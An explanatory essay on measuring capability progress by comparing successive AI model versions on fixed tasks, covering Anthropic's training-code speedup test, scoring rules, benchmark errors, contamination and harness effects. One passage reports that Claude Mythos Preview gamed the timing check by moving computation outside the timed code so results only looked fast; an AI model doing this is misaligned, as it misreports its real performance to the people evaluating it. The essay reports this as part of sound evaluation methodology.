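# Comparing successive AI model versions on a fixed task to measure capability progress

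## What a fixed-task comparison measures

A fixed-task comparison gives an earlier and a later AI model the same task, with the same instructions, materials and scoring, and compares the results. Researchers, AI companies and ordinary users use these comparisons to judge how fast AI is improving. The tasks range from one-line drawing prompts (a pelican on a bicycle, an otter on an aeroplane) to whole software projects. Differences between the results are easy to see but harder to explain, because the newer model may be more capable, or it may have had better tools, more tries, or a person who corrected it along the way.

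### The training-code test

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes a test that the company repeats each time it releases a Claude model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success beforehand. Claude then rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The score is the speedup, which is the running time of the starting code divided by that of the finished code. If the starting code took 100 seconds, a 4× speedup would cut that to 25 seconds and a 50× speedup to 2 seconds.

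Anthropic gives the details in its system cards, the documents in which it reports its tests of each new model. The code trains a small language model using only CPUs. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic explained that it chose this task because such code can be improved in many ways, of very unequal value, which leaves a lot of room for skill. To meet the threshold Anthropic set, a model's average score had to match the 4× reached by an expert's reference solution.

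Neither model passed the threshold in May 2025. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.5 far exceeded it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a figure twice that of Opus 4.5, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports an even higher one.

| Model | Date of system card | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 1.875× |
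| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.993× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.53× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 51.91× |

Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4× speedup. It concludes that in this part of research, Claude went from very helpful to superhuman in under a year. That is fair if it means the average run now beats what an expert achieves in a working day. But an expert with more time would presumably reach a higher speedup, and Anthropic gives no figure for a week of work. It would therefore be a mistake to divide Claude's 52× by the human's 4× and call the model thirteen times better than a person.

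Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that readers should not treat it as a speedup of real-world AI training. This room is generally called *headroom*, the distance between a model's score and the best score the task allows. Careless starting code leaves plenty of headroom, so a tester could produce a larger multiple simply by writing worse starting code. Anthropic therefore tells readers to set the absolute multiple aside and look at the like-for-like comparison, across models and against the human.

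The arithmetic partly supports that advice. Both speedups have the same starting time in the numerator, so it cancels when the later score is divided by the earlier one. Dividing 51.91 by 2.993 gives about 17, so on average Mythos Preview's finished code ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's, however slow the original was. The starting code still matters because it determines which flaws the models can find. A flaw that every model repairs raises all the scores by the same factor, but one that only the stronger model finds widens the gap between the models.

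### What goes into a score

A *like-for-like comparison* is one in which only the model version differs. Checking whether a given comparison meets that standard takes a few terms.

A *model version* is a particular trained model, identified by its name and, where possible, by a fixed, dated snapshot. The name alone can refer to more than one snapshot. Anthropic saves several during training, and the Opus 4.5 card notes that many of its dangerous-capability evaluations report the highest score from any of them. The 16.53× result may therefore come from a slightly different model than the one customers received.

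Models read and write text in *tokens*, chunks that are often shorter than a word, and developers use tokens to measure both the length and the price of a model's work. A language model only produces tokens. The *harness*, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and feedback and controls when it stops. An *attempt* is one run at the task, with no memory of earlier tries. A *round* is one step within an attempt in which the model revises its work after feedback, such as a cycle of rewriting and timing in the training-code test. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 30 attempts at every evaluation in this group, and each attempt had many rounds.

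Two more terms complete the list. The *budget* is the limit on tokens, money, time, attempts or rounds that a model may use. *Human guidance* is anything a person adds after setting the task that changes the result, such as a hint, a correction or the choice of the best output among several. A score then depends on the following:

score = f(model, harness, budget, guidance, scoring) + noise

Nobody can write out the function f, but the notation is useful because it shows what happens when an earlier model's score is subtracted from a later one's. The difference isolates the model's effect only if the harness, budget, guidance and scoring are the same for both models, and even then the noise remains. Anthropic's own documents contain examples of nearly every way such a comparison can go wrong.

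Take the harness. Another task in the same group asks the model to speed up a kernel, a small routine that does the heavy computation in AI systems. Opus 4.5's best run reached 252×. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, Anthropic found, Opus 4.6 managed 190× at best; with an experimental scaffold the same model reached 427×. Someone who put 252 beside 427 would conclude that the newer model was 1.7 times as good. On the standard scaffold, however, its best run was about a quarter worse than its predecessor's, and the change of scaffold multiplied the score by 2.2. (These are all best runs, so luck may explain part of the drop.)

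The budget also matters. Opus 4.5 has an "effort" setting that controls how many tokens it uses on a problem, and Anthropic shows its accuracy on a standard software-engineering test at different levels of token use. For the training-code test, the May 2025 card plots average speedup against the number of tool calls (times the model ran a program or used another tool). A score without a stated budget is one point on a curve like that, and Anthropic gives no token or time limit in its entries for the training-code test. Budgets can also differ by accident. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered a bug that had restricted models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take in at once) even when they could handle a million. It reran Opus 4.6 to see whether the scores changed, and the training-code figure stayed at 34×.

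The number of attempts is part of the budget too, and giving models different numbers of attempts can reverse their ranking. On a set of creative biology questions, Anthropic measured an average score of 0.37 for Sonnet 4 and 0.45 for Opus 4. When it kept only the best of 30 attempts at each question, the scores rose to 0.74 and 0.81. Comparing Sonnet 4's best-of-30 score with Opus 4's average would wrongly put Sonnet 4 far ahead.

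In the training-code test, as Anthropic describes it, the model does the optimising by itself, so human guidance should play no part, but in everyday use it can. The Mythos Preview card includes a session in which a user asked for a technical tutorial and caught four independent factual errors over 38 turns. The model corrected each one only after the user had prompted it to check. Anyone who saw only the finished tutorial would credit the model with the user's corrections. Guidance can be hard to distinguish from the harness. Anthropic's scaffold for the kernel task repeatedly encourages the model to consider whether it could do more. This prompt is part of the harness because software delivers it to every model alike, but it would be guidance if a person typed the same words to one model and not to the other.

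A scoring rule can work for years on weaker models and then fail on a stronger one, so it makes sense to inspect the later score first. Anthropic fixed the scoring for its training-code test in advance. But it reports that Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved all the relevant computation there, so the timed part only looked up a finished answer. The measured speedup would have been enormous, even though the code trained nothing faster. Anthropic had not seen this trick from earlier models in these evaluations. It excluded such trials from the final scores, and people checked the top-scoring trials by hand.

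Finally, the results contain noise from at least two sources. The model's output varies between attempts. Opus 4's best runs in May 2025 exceeded 4×, although its average was just under 3×. The measurement also varies. In a separate optimisation session, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, many of them reruns of identical code. The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, and the model recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best even though the code had not improved.

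### Three questions about progress

People compare successive model versions on a fixed task to learn whether the later model is better at that task, how much better it is, and how fast models in general are improving. Each of these questions needs more evidence than the one before, and much confusion about AI progress comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to all three.

The training-code test shows convincingly that later models did better across the range from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, leaving aside by how much. Luck or a small change of prompt is unlikely to explain a jump from 3× to 16.5×. Later models do not always do better, however, and Anthropic found that Sonnet 4 generally did worse on this test than the older Sonnet 3.7. A test can detect a difference only while there is room for scores to improve. By April 2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting the tasks in the group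 that are scored from 0 to 1, because they no longer separated recent models. It kept the tasks without a maximum score, including the training-code test, as points of comparison.

A fixed-task comparison also measures progress only on that task. The training-code speedup doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but performance fell on a related task. That task requires the model to build a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) for an unfamiliar language, and the pass rate on its complex tests dropped from 69.37% to 65.83%.

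Speedup is an awkward unit for measuring how much better a model is, because code that runs 17 times as fast does not imply 17 times the ability. For the kernel task, Anthropic estimates that a 4× speedup represents about one hour of human effort, 200× about eight hours and 300× about forty. The fifty-fold rise from 4× to 200× therefore takes a person about seven more hours, while the 1.5-fold rise from 200× to 300× takes about another 32. For the training-code test, Anthropic has published only one such conversion, four to eight hours for 4×, so 34× and 52× cannot be soundly converted into hours of expert work. The improvement can be defensibly stated only as a ratio of running speeds on this code, under these conditions.

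Estimating how fast models are improving requires dates and a much larger assumption, that progress on one task can represent progress elsewhere. The figures of 3× and 52×, eleven months apart, imply a doubling time of under three months if one accepts the multiple as the unit of progress. Even the interval is debatable, since Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card appeared.

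The assumption about other tasks is the weaker part. Anthropic's table for Mythos Preview gives the same models' results on several tasks from the same group. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the training-code speedup roughly tripled, the error on a forecasting task fell by a fifth, and the pass rate on the complex compiler tests rose from 69% to 77%. The rate of progress between the two models therefore depends on which task is used to measure it.

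## Choosing the task and fixing how it is scored

The choice of task deserves as much care as the choice of models, because the measured rate of progress depends on the task. A task can measure progress only if the earlier model scores above the minimum, the later model scores below the maximum, and better work earns a higher score. Many appealing tasks fail one of these conditions. Others meet them for a year or two, until models reach the maximum score or someone discovers that the answer key was wrong.

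### Floors, ceilings and headroom

The *floor* of a test is the score that a system without the relevant ability would get, which is often above zero. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that AI companies cited for years, random guessing earns 25%. GPT-2, an early language model, scored 32.4%, only about seven points better than chance, according to Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Two models that both score this low will look alike even if one is noticeably better.

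The *ceiling* is the highest score that good work can earn, and it is often below 100%. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% a year later. That is a rise of only 1.5 points, but measured from a ceiling of 93.5%, avoidable errors fell by almost a third, from 4.8 points to 3.3. Lee points out that scores this close together may differ only by chance, so it is hard to know which description to believe.

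The scoring rule can create a ceiling even where the task has none. Suppose that an earlier model makes a program run 5 times as fast and a later model makes it run 50 times as fast:

| Scoring rule | Earlier model | Later model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, with a pass at 4× | Pass | Pass | None |
| Graded, one point per 1×, up to 10 | 5 | 10 | Twofold |
| Open-ended, the speedup itself | 5 | 50 | Tenfold |

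Pass/fail scoring takes little effort and leaves little to dispute. It works well on a large set of tasks of varied difficulty, where the share of passes can rise gradually. On a single task, it shows only whether the pass mark falls between the two models. A graded score, such as the share of requested features that work, captures partial success but still has a maximum. Open-ended scores avoid that limit, which is why Anthropic's training-code test could still distinguish models after the company had dropped its 0-to-1 tasks. However, their unit is hard to interpret, and they give a large reward to any trick that makes the measured time falsely short.

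Including tasks of varied difficulty delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human programmer. The hardest tasks in its suite take people about 30 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of these, METR could no longer place a firm upper bound on the model's ability, and its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Saturation in this kind of suite produces very wide confidence intervals, whereas on MMLU it produced scores bunched under a maximum.

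A short pilot catches most of these problems. The tester scores an empty or constant answer to find the floor, an expert's solution to see what good work scores, and several attempts by the earlier model to see where it falls between them. If two pilot outputs of clearly different quality get the same score, the tester should change the scoring rule before anyone sees the later model's work, because afterwards it is too easy to choose the rule that gives the expected result.

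The pilot should also check that a high score requires good work. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) describe a testbed for choosing among models for particular business uses, such as moving database code from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL. When they checked 216 converted units against a real Oracle database, they could confirm only 108 as correct. Counting the units that installed without an error would have rewarded a model for code that loads but does the wrong thing. Their method includes a "null-agent" check to confirm that an agent doing no useful work cannot earn a good mark.

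### What has to stay frozen

Once the task works, nothing about it can change until the last model has run. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days, is a good template. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the full prompt and the limits that apply to every model.

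| What to freeze | How FrontierMath does it | What an unnoticed change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One text, with only the problem and answer type filled in | Give one model a hint or a more convenient format |
| Files | A numbered version of the problem set | Replace hard problems with easier ones |
| Software versions | Exact releases of eight Python libraries | Make working code fail, or slow code run fast |
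| Tests | The submitted function must return the answer within 30 seconds | Accept answers that the old tests rejected |
| Stopping rule | Forced submission at 660,000 tokens, hard stop at 1,000,000 | Let one model keep working for longer |
| Scorer | One point for a correct answer, none for a wrong or missing one | Move every score up or down |

For a speed test, the list should also include the machine. Grynets and colleagues compute a hash of each test plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Their testbed blocks comparisons between values measured under different conditions. Someone testing two models at home can get much of the same protection by keeping the test in a folder that nobody edits and recording the folder's checksum.

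Sometimes a tester has to correct a mistake in a frozen task. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how to do this without spoiling the comparison. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two of the hardest problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the models' existing answers, and five model configurations gained a point. The other had an error in the problem statement, so Epoch had to run models again on the corrected problem. It then raised the version number.

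For any fixed task, old outputs need rescoring when the scorer changes, and models need new runs when the task itself changes. Epoch reran only the models that had scored above 10%, so a weaker model could have missed credit it deserved. Each of the 48 private problems in that tier is worth about two percentage points.

### Judging old and new outputs together

A program can check a number against an answer key, but drawings, essays and user interfaces need a judge, either a person or another AI model. Judges change. Someone who gave a drawing 6 out of 10 two years ago may give a similar one 4 today, having seen many better drawings in the meantime. An AI judge changes whenever its developer replaces it with a new version. If a recorded score is the quality of the work plus the leniency of the judge, then

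later score − earlier score = difference in quality + difference in leniency

and the two recorded scores give no way to separate the terms. Say the old judge gave the earlier model 6 and a new judge gives the later model 7. The whole point might come from the new judge being kinder. To find out, the tester has to show the new judge the old output as well. If that also gets a 7, this judge sees no progress. Testers should therefore keep the outputs themselves, since a saved score cannot be rescored.

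Even a single judge can treat the two models differently. A person who knows which drawing came from the newer model will probably expect it to be better, and people also grow stricter or more generous over a long session. The usual precautions are to strip out model names, dates and telling file names, to mix the old and new outputs into one batch, and to shuffle it. Random order does not stop a judge's standards from shifting during the session, but it spreads the shift over both models. (Blinding is rarely perfect, since a regular user may recognise a model's style.)

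AI judges need the same treatment and have some biases of their own. Research reviewed by Grynets and colleagues finds that the position and length of an answer affect their judgments, and that they favour text they generated themselves. Side-by-side comparisons should therefore present each pair in both orders. Grynets and colleagues also suggest using a judge from a different model family when comparing vendors, although they acknowledge that one of their own tests did not do this. When both versions come from one company, a judge from another company seems safer.

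A few duplicates hidden in the batch will show how consistent the judge is. In the database work, an AI judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0, the setting that removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's output. At that rate, a judge that scored the same 50 outputs twice would change about eight verdicts. With a judge this inconsistent, a gap of two or three items is very weak evidence of a difference between model versions.

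### The apparent decline of GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), released in July 2023, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 using identical prompts. The models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and were told to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4 seemed to have lost most of its ability to recognise prime numbers in three months. Many users already suspected that it had got worse, and they took the paper as proof.

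The original test of whether GPT-4 could identify primes used 500 numbers that were all prime, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. A null-agent check would have quickly exposed this flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. They drew these from the same range as the primes and excluded numbers with small factors, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction.

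A little algebra shows how this produces a collapse. Let *s* be the share of primes in the test, and suppose that a model answers "prime" with probability *q* whatever the number is. Then

accuracy = *s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *q*)

Let *s* be the share of primes in the test and *q* the probability that the model answers "prime", whatever the number. With only primes in the test, *s* is 1 and the accuracy equals *q*, so *q* values of 0.976 and 0.024 reproduce the published scores exactly. With equal numbers of primes and composites, *s* is one half and the accuracy is 50% for any value of *q*. The original test therefore measured which answer the model tended to give. Transcripts support this reading. In one, the March version listed the possible divisors of 19,997 and said that none of them worked, without doing any of the divisions.

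The coding result had a different flaw. On 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, the share of GPT-4's answers that the site's automatic judge accepted fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started wrapping its code in the marks that chat windows use to format code, and the judge could not run a file containing them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study ignored whether the code was correct. Their objection is slightly unfair, since an accepted answer also had to pass LeetCode's tests, but they were right about the effect of the extra marks.

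Chen and colleagues revised their paper that August in response. When they scored the code again without the surrounding text, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, whereas the original scoring had shown a steep decline. The original score still reflected how well GPT-4 followed instructions, because the prompt had asked for code only and the June version added other text.

Formatting can also exaggerate a later model's improvement. "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested a program that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and answer questions. The program's score rose from 1.2% with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 37.8% with the June 2023 version. In one March example, the model found the correct answer, but the program could not read it because it was in the wrong format.

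The revised paper reports a change that the critique does not explain. It added a task in which GPT-4 had to count "happy" numbers, which reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of the squares of their digits. When GPT-4 was told to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%, so the June version gained little from being told to reason.

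Narayanan and Kapoor describe changes of this kind as changes in behaviour, which developers regularly alter through further training, not losses of capability. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't help a user whose prompt has stopped working. A fixed-task comparison that uses one prompt therefore measures only how each version responds to that prompt. To claim that an ability has disappeared, the tester should at least try a second prompt and a scorer that tolerates harmless formatting.

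### Established tests also break

A widely used benchmark has had more scrutiny than a homemade task, but it may still be faulty. SWE-bench Verified became the standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI released it in August 2024. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software, chosen after experts reviewed 1,699 problems, with three people reviewing each. The model is given a problem's description and the code, and its fix must pass hidden tests.

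OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. One accepted a fix only if it contained a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features beyond those described. In one case, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one.

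Of the 138 audited problems, 59.4% were faulty, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would therefore reach a ceiling of about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so much of the apparent slowdown may be due to the test. The audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it is a poor way to find tests that are too easy.

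OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers in a separate review counted 249, or 34.1%. As with the benchmark's predecessor, many tests were too strict. Others were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass, and the engineers considered this leniency the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

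The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the worst case, if all 249 broken tasks went from a fail to an undeserved pass, they would account for 34 of the 57 points. The other 23 points would come from tasks that the engineers did not mark as broken. Later models therefore did better on those tasks, at least if other conditions were equal and the models had not seen the answers, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

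FrontierMath needed even more correction. Epoch AI had expert reviewers recheck a random sample of the problems, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected set of 12 June changed 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350. That is roughly eight times the rate the expert reviewers had estimated, which is a reason to be cautious about any benchmark whose only assurance of correctness is expert review.

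In the hardest tier, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems. If each fault had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old set and 100% on the new one. Comparing an earlier model's old score with a later model's new score would therefore count Epoch's corrections as progress by the later model. To prevent this, Epoch ran a selection of older models on the corrected set. The news digest Backlist reports in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Errors that affect all models alike can leave the ranking unchanged, but the gaps between models' scores are less reliable.

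A benchmark's name is not enough to identify the task, because two scores under the same name may come from different problems and different software. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI labels the test "Flawed", says it uses 484 of the 500 problems, and notes a major upgrade of the harness in February 2026.

### Contamination

*Contamination* is the presence of a task or its solutions in a model's training data. Most flaws in a test affect both models to some degree, but contamination tends to favour the later one. If the earlier model finished training before the task appeared, it cannot have been trained on the task. By the time the later model is trained, the task, other people's answers and discussions of what a good answer looks like may all be online. Epoch AI tracks outside solutions to the open mathematics problems in one of its benchmarks partly because a published solution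 may end up in the training data of later models.

OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

Memory can also help a model that doesn't recite the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible because of what their tests required. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned, from memory, that later versions of the software had introduced a parameter of that name. A human expert might know this too, but the earlier model in a comparison might lack this knowledge, and the score would then measure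 familiarity with the project's history. Questioning a model can prove that it has seen a task, but a model that fails to recite the answer may still have seen it.

The most direct remedy is to keep the task private. Most FrontierMath problems are unpublished. For test data that is published, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, unique markers that let developers find and remove test files before training. However, outsiders cannot check private problems for errors, and somebody always has access. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

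Another option is to use new tasks. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises keeping test tasks newer than the model, and Chen and colleagues tested coding on the latest LeetCode problems, which had no public solutions before December 2022. A fixed-task comparison needs the same task for both models, so evaluators have to run the earlier model on the new task too, while that model is still available. They cannot use its score on an older task instead. Small variants of an existing task, with new numbers, names or objects, are easier to make, but they protect only against memorised answers. A model that has learned the general method from published solutions will still apply it to the variant.

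For a task that is already famous, the best check is to add unfamiliar siblings. A tester who wants to use the pelican on a bicycle can also ask for several other animals on other vehicles, give the whole set to both models, and compare the gains:

possible familiarity effect = gain on the famous task − average gain on its siblings

If the score on the pelican task rises from 4 to 9 while scores on the sibling tasks rise from 4 to 7, three of the five points look like general improvement in drawing, and the other two may come from familiarity with pelicans. The sibling tasks have to be about as hard as the pelican task, and similar scores from the earlier model are some evidence that they are. Equal gains are weaker evidence of general improvement than they seem, because a company that trained its model on drawings of animals on vehicles in general would raise the scores on all of these tasks.

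## Giving the earlier and the later model the same conditions

Even when the task is sound and the scorer is frozen, test conditions can change between the two models' runs, which are often months apart. In a test reported in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a virology protocol with Claude's help. Experts who used Opus 4 had two days and scored 0.50 on average, those who used Opus 4.5 had four days and scored 0.61, and those who used Opus 4.6 had three days and scored 0.52. Groups with more time scored higher, so although the scores alone suggest that Opus 4.6 lost most of Opus 4.5's gain, the time limits could account for some of the difference. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility, but the published averages are not enough to determine how much the time limits mattered.

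### Which model answered

Some model names are *aliases*, which a company can redirect to a newer snapshot without changing the name. Whether an undated name is an alias varies between companies and even within one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which compared harnesses on five models, used dated versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 because their undated names were aliases. For Claude models from 4.6 onwards, the undated name refers to a fixed snapshot. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had no more precise name, so Google could have changed the model between two runs without any visible sign.

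Once a company retires a model snapshot, outsiders cannot run it again unless they have a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Its old score is then comparable only with that of a later model run under the same conditions. A tester should therefore run the new model in the old harness, even if it is dated, because a new harness would add a second difference between the two runs that nobody could remove by rerunning the earlier model. It is safer still to run extra attempts with the earlier model before the company retires it.

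In many dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic reports the score of a model's highest-scoring snapshot. For Opus 4.6, the snapshots included "helpful-only" ones without the usual safety training. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to look for danger but a poor way to compare versions, because the version with more snapshots has more chances of a high score.

In some recent products, the model that answers may not be the one the user selected. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that automatic checks examine every request to Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. If a request seems to involve offensive cybersecurity, certain kinds of biology or a few other sensitive subjects, an older Opus model may answer it. One of those subjects is a narrow set of AI-development tasks, including kernel development for some unusual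 chips, so an outsider trying to reproduce parts of Anthropic's own research tests could end up scoring the wrong model. The checks also read files and search results, so a harmless prompt can trigger a switch. Anthropic applies similar checks to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

This *fallback* is on by default in Anthropic's apps. Developers who use the API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, have to turn it on, and otherwise they get a refusal. Either arrangement can distort a comparison. Suppose that Opus 4.8 solves 80% of a set of tasks, that Fable 5 would solve 90%, and that the checks block a fifth of the tasks, which are no harder than the rest. With fallback to Opus 4.8, the score recorded for Fable 5 is

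0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%

If Opus 4.8 answers the fifth of the tasks that are blocked for Fable 5, the tester is comparing Opus 4.8 with itself on those tasks, and the measured gain shrinks from 10 points to 8. If there is no fallback and refusals count as failures, Fable 5 scores 72%, which makes it look worse than the older model. The tester can also drop the blocked tasks for both models. This gives the best estimate of what the model can do, but it leaves out the refusals that a user would meet.

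The usage field in the logs is the dependable record of which model answered, because it lists each model involved. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn developers against relying on the name of the model they requested. When a check blocks a request before any text has appeared, a streamed reply starts with the older model's answer and shows no marker. Later turns in the same conversation may also go straight to the older model without a marker. When the block comes partway through, the older model continues from the unfinished text, so one answer can contain text from both models. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, several sub-agents can work on parts of a job in parallel, and only the one that triggers a check switches model.

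The fallback arrangement has changed. In June 2026 Bricken and colleagues described Opus 4.8 as the only fallback model. Anthropic updated the biology check in August, and by September it was sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Two people who tested "Fable 5" on the same biology questions that summer may therefore have tested different combinations of models.

### Effort, temperature, instructions and tools

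Matching the reasoning effort is difficult because a higher setting does not always give a higher score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores at six effort levels on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. With the harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum. With no reasoning it scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort, so a tester who had tried only those two settings would have concluded that reasoning made the model worse.

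Effort labels also change between versions. Anthropic revised the effort setting for Opus 4.6 to have four levels, with "high" as the default. "High" may not produce the same amount of thinking in an earlier and a later model. The tester can match the label, the number of tokens, the cost, or the default that most users get, and each choice is reasonable for some purpose. Running both models at two or three levels is better than arguing about which level is fair. Starace turned reasoning off for all five models, partly because costs rose unpredictably in pilot runs. That kept the setting constant, but it could have held some models back more than others.

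If the API accepts a temperature value, the tester should set the same one for both models. If it doesn't, the tester should record that the default applied.

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Chat apps add one that the user does not see, and may also add memories of earlier conversations, so a comparison made in an app compares two products. The effect of a system prompt is easy to overestimate. In *js262-faceoff*, Seconds_0 (2026) ran a contest in which models had to make a program faster, then repeated it with one intended change, a revised system prompt for the two Fable 5 runs. One of those runs won the repeat, with a program 5.19 times as fast as the original. But the results of the six unchanged runs also shifted between the two contests, by as much as the new prompt's apparent effect and in one case by about twice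 as much, so the contest gives no good reason to credit the prompt.

Tools with the same name can still differ. Starace gave the models a web-search tool that, where possible, used the search service of each model's own company. Gemini could not at first combine Google's search with the other tools, so Starace patched the testing software. Comparing two versions from one company avoids part of this problem, but the web changes between their runs, and the later model may find pages that discuss the task. Using an archived set of pages removes that difference, but it also tests less of the models' search skill.

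### One harness for both, or the best one for each

With these settings matched, the tester still has to choose a harness. Using the same harness for both models isolates the effect of changing the model and shows what would happen if someone swapped the new model into an existing product and changed nothing else.

A shared harness may suit one version better. Anthropic refines the prompts for its research tests by studying failures and writing instructions to address them, which fits the harness to whichever models were failing at the time. A later model may not need those instructions, or may do better without them. Other harnesses favor the later model because they require more planning than the earlier one can manage.

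Giving each model its best harness measures what people could achieve with it at each date, which is more useful for finding out when AI became able to do a job. But the comparison mixes progress in models with progress in software, and it depends on how hard anyone looked for a good harness. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning harnesses for two of its models and did less for the others. The result also depends on whether the earlier model gets the best harness available when it came out, which shows what its users could do then, or the best one available now, which shows what the model could have done all along.

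Running both models in both harnesses gives four scores and separates these effects. Seconds_0 did this for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The task was to write a JavaScript engine, the program that runs the code in web pages, from scratch in C. Each model had eight hours plus a one-hour wrap-up, on identical rented machines, with no human help. The score was the share of 91,280 official test cases that the engine passed. In the default harness, Opus 4.7 passed 65.1%, Opus 4.8 passed 88.9% and Fable 5 passed 97.7%. Seconds_0 ran only the two newer models in the second harness, which set effort to maximum and prompted the model to divide the work among parallel sub-agents.

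| Harness | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.9% | 97.7% | 8.8 points |
| Parallel, maximum effort | 92.8% | 96.8% | 4.0 points |
| Each model's better result | 92.8% | 97.7% | 4.9 points |

The measured gain more than halves when both models move to the parallel harness, which helped Opus 4.8 by 3.9 points and cost Fable 5 0.9. This makes it impossible to divide progress neatly into a model part and a harness part. From Opus 4.8 in the default harness to Fable 5 in the parallel one, the score rose by 7.9 points. Changing the model first gives

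7.9 = 8.8 (model) − 0.9 (harness)

and changing the harness first gives

7.9 = 3.9 (harness) + 4.0 (model)

Both sums are correct. The model's contribution depends on the harness in which someone measures it.

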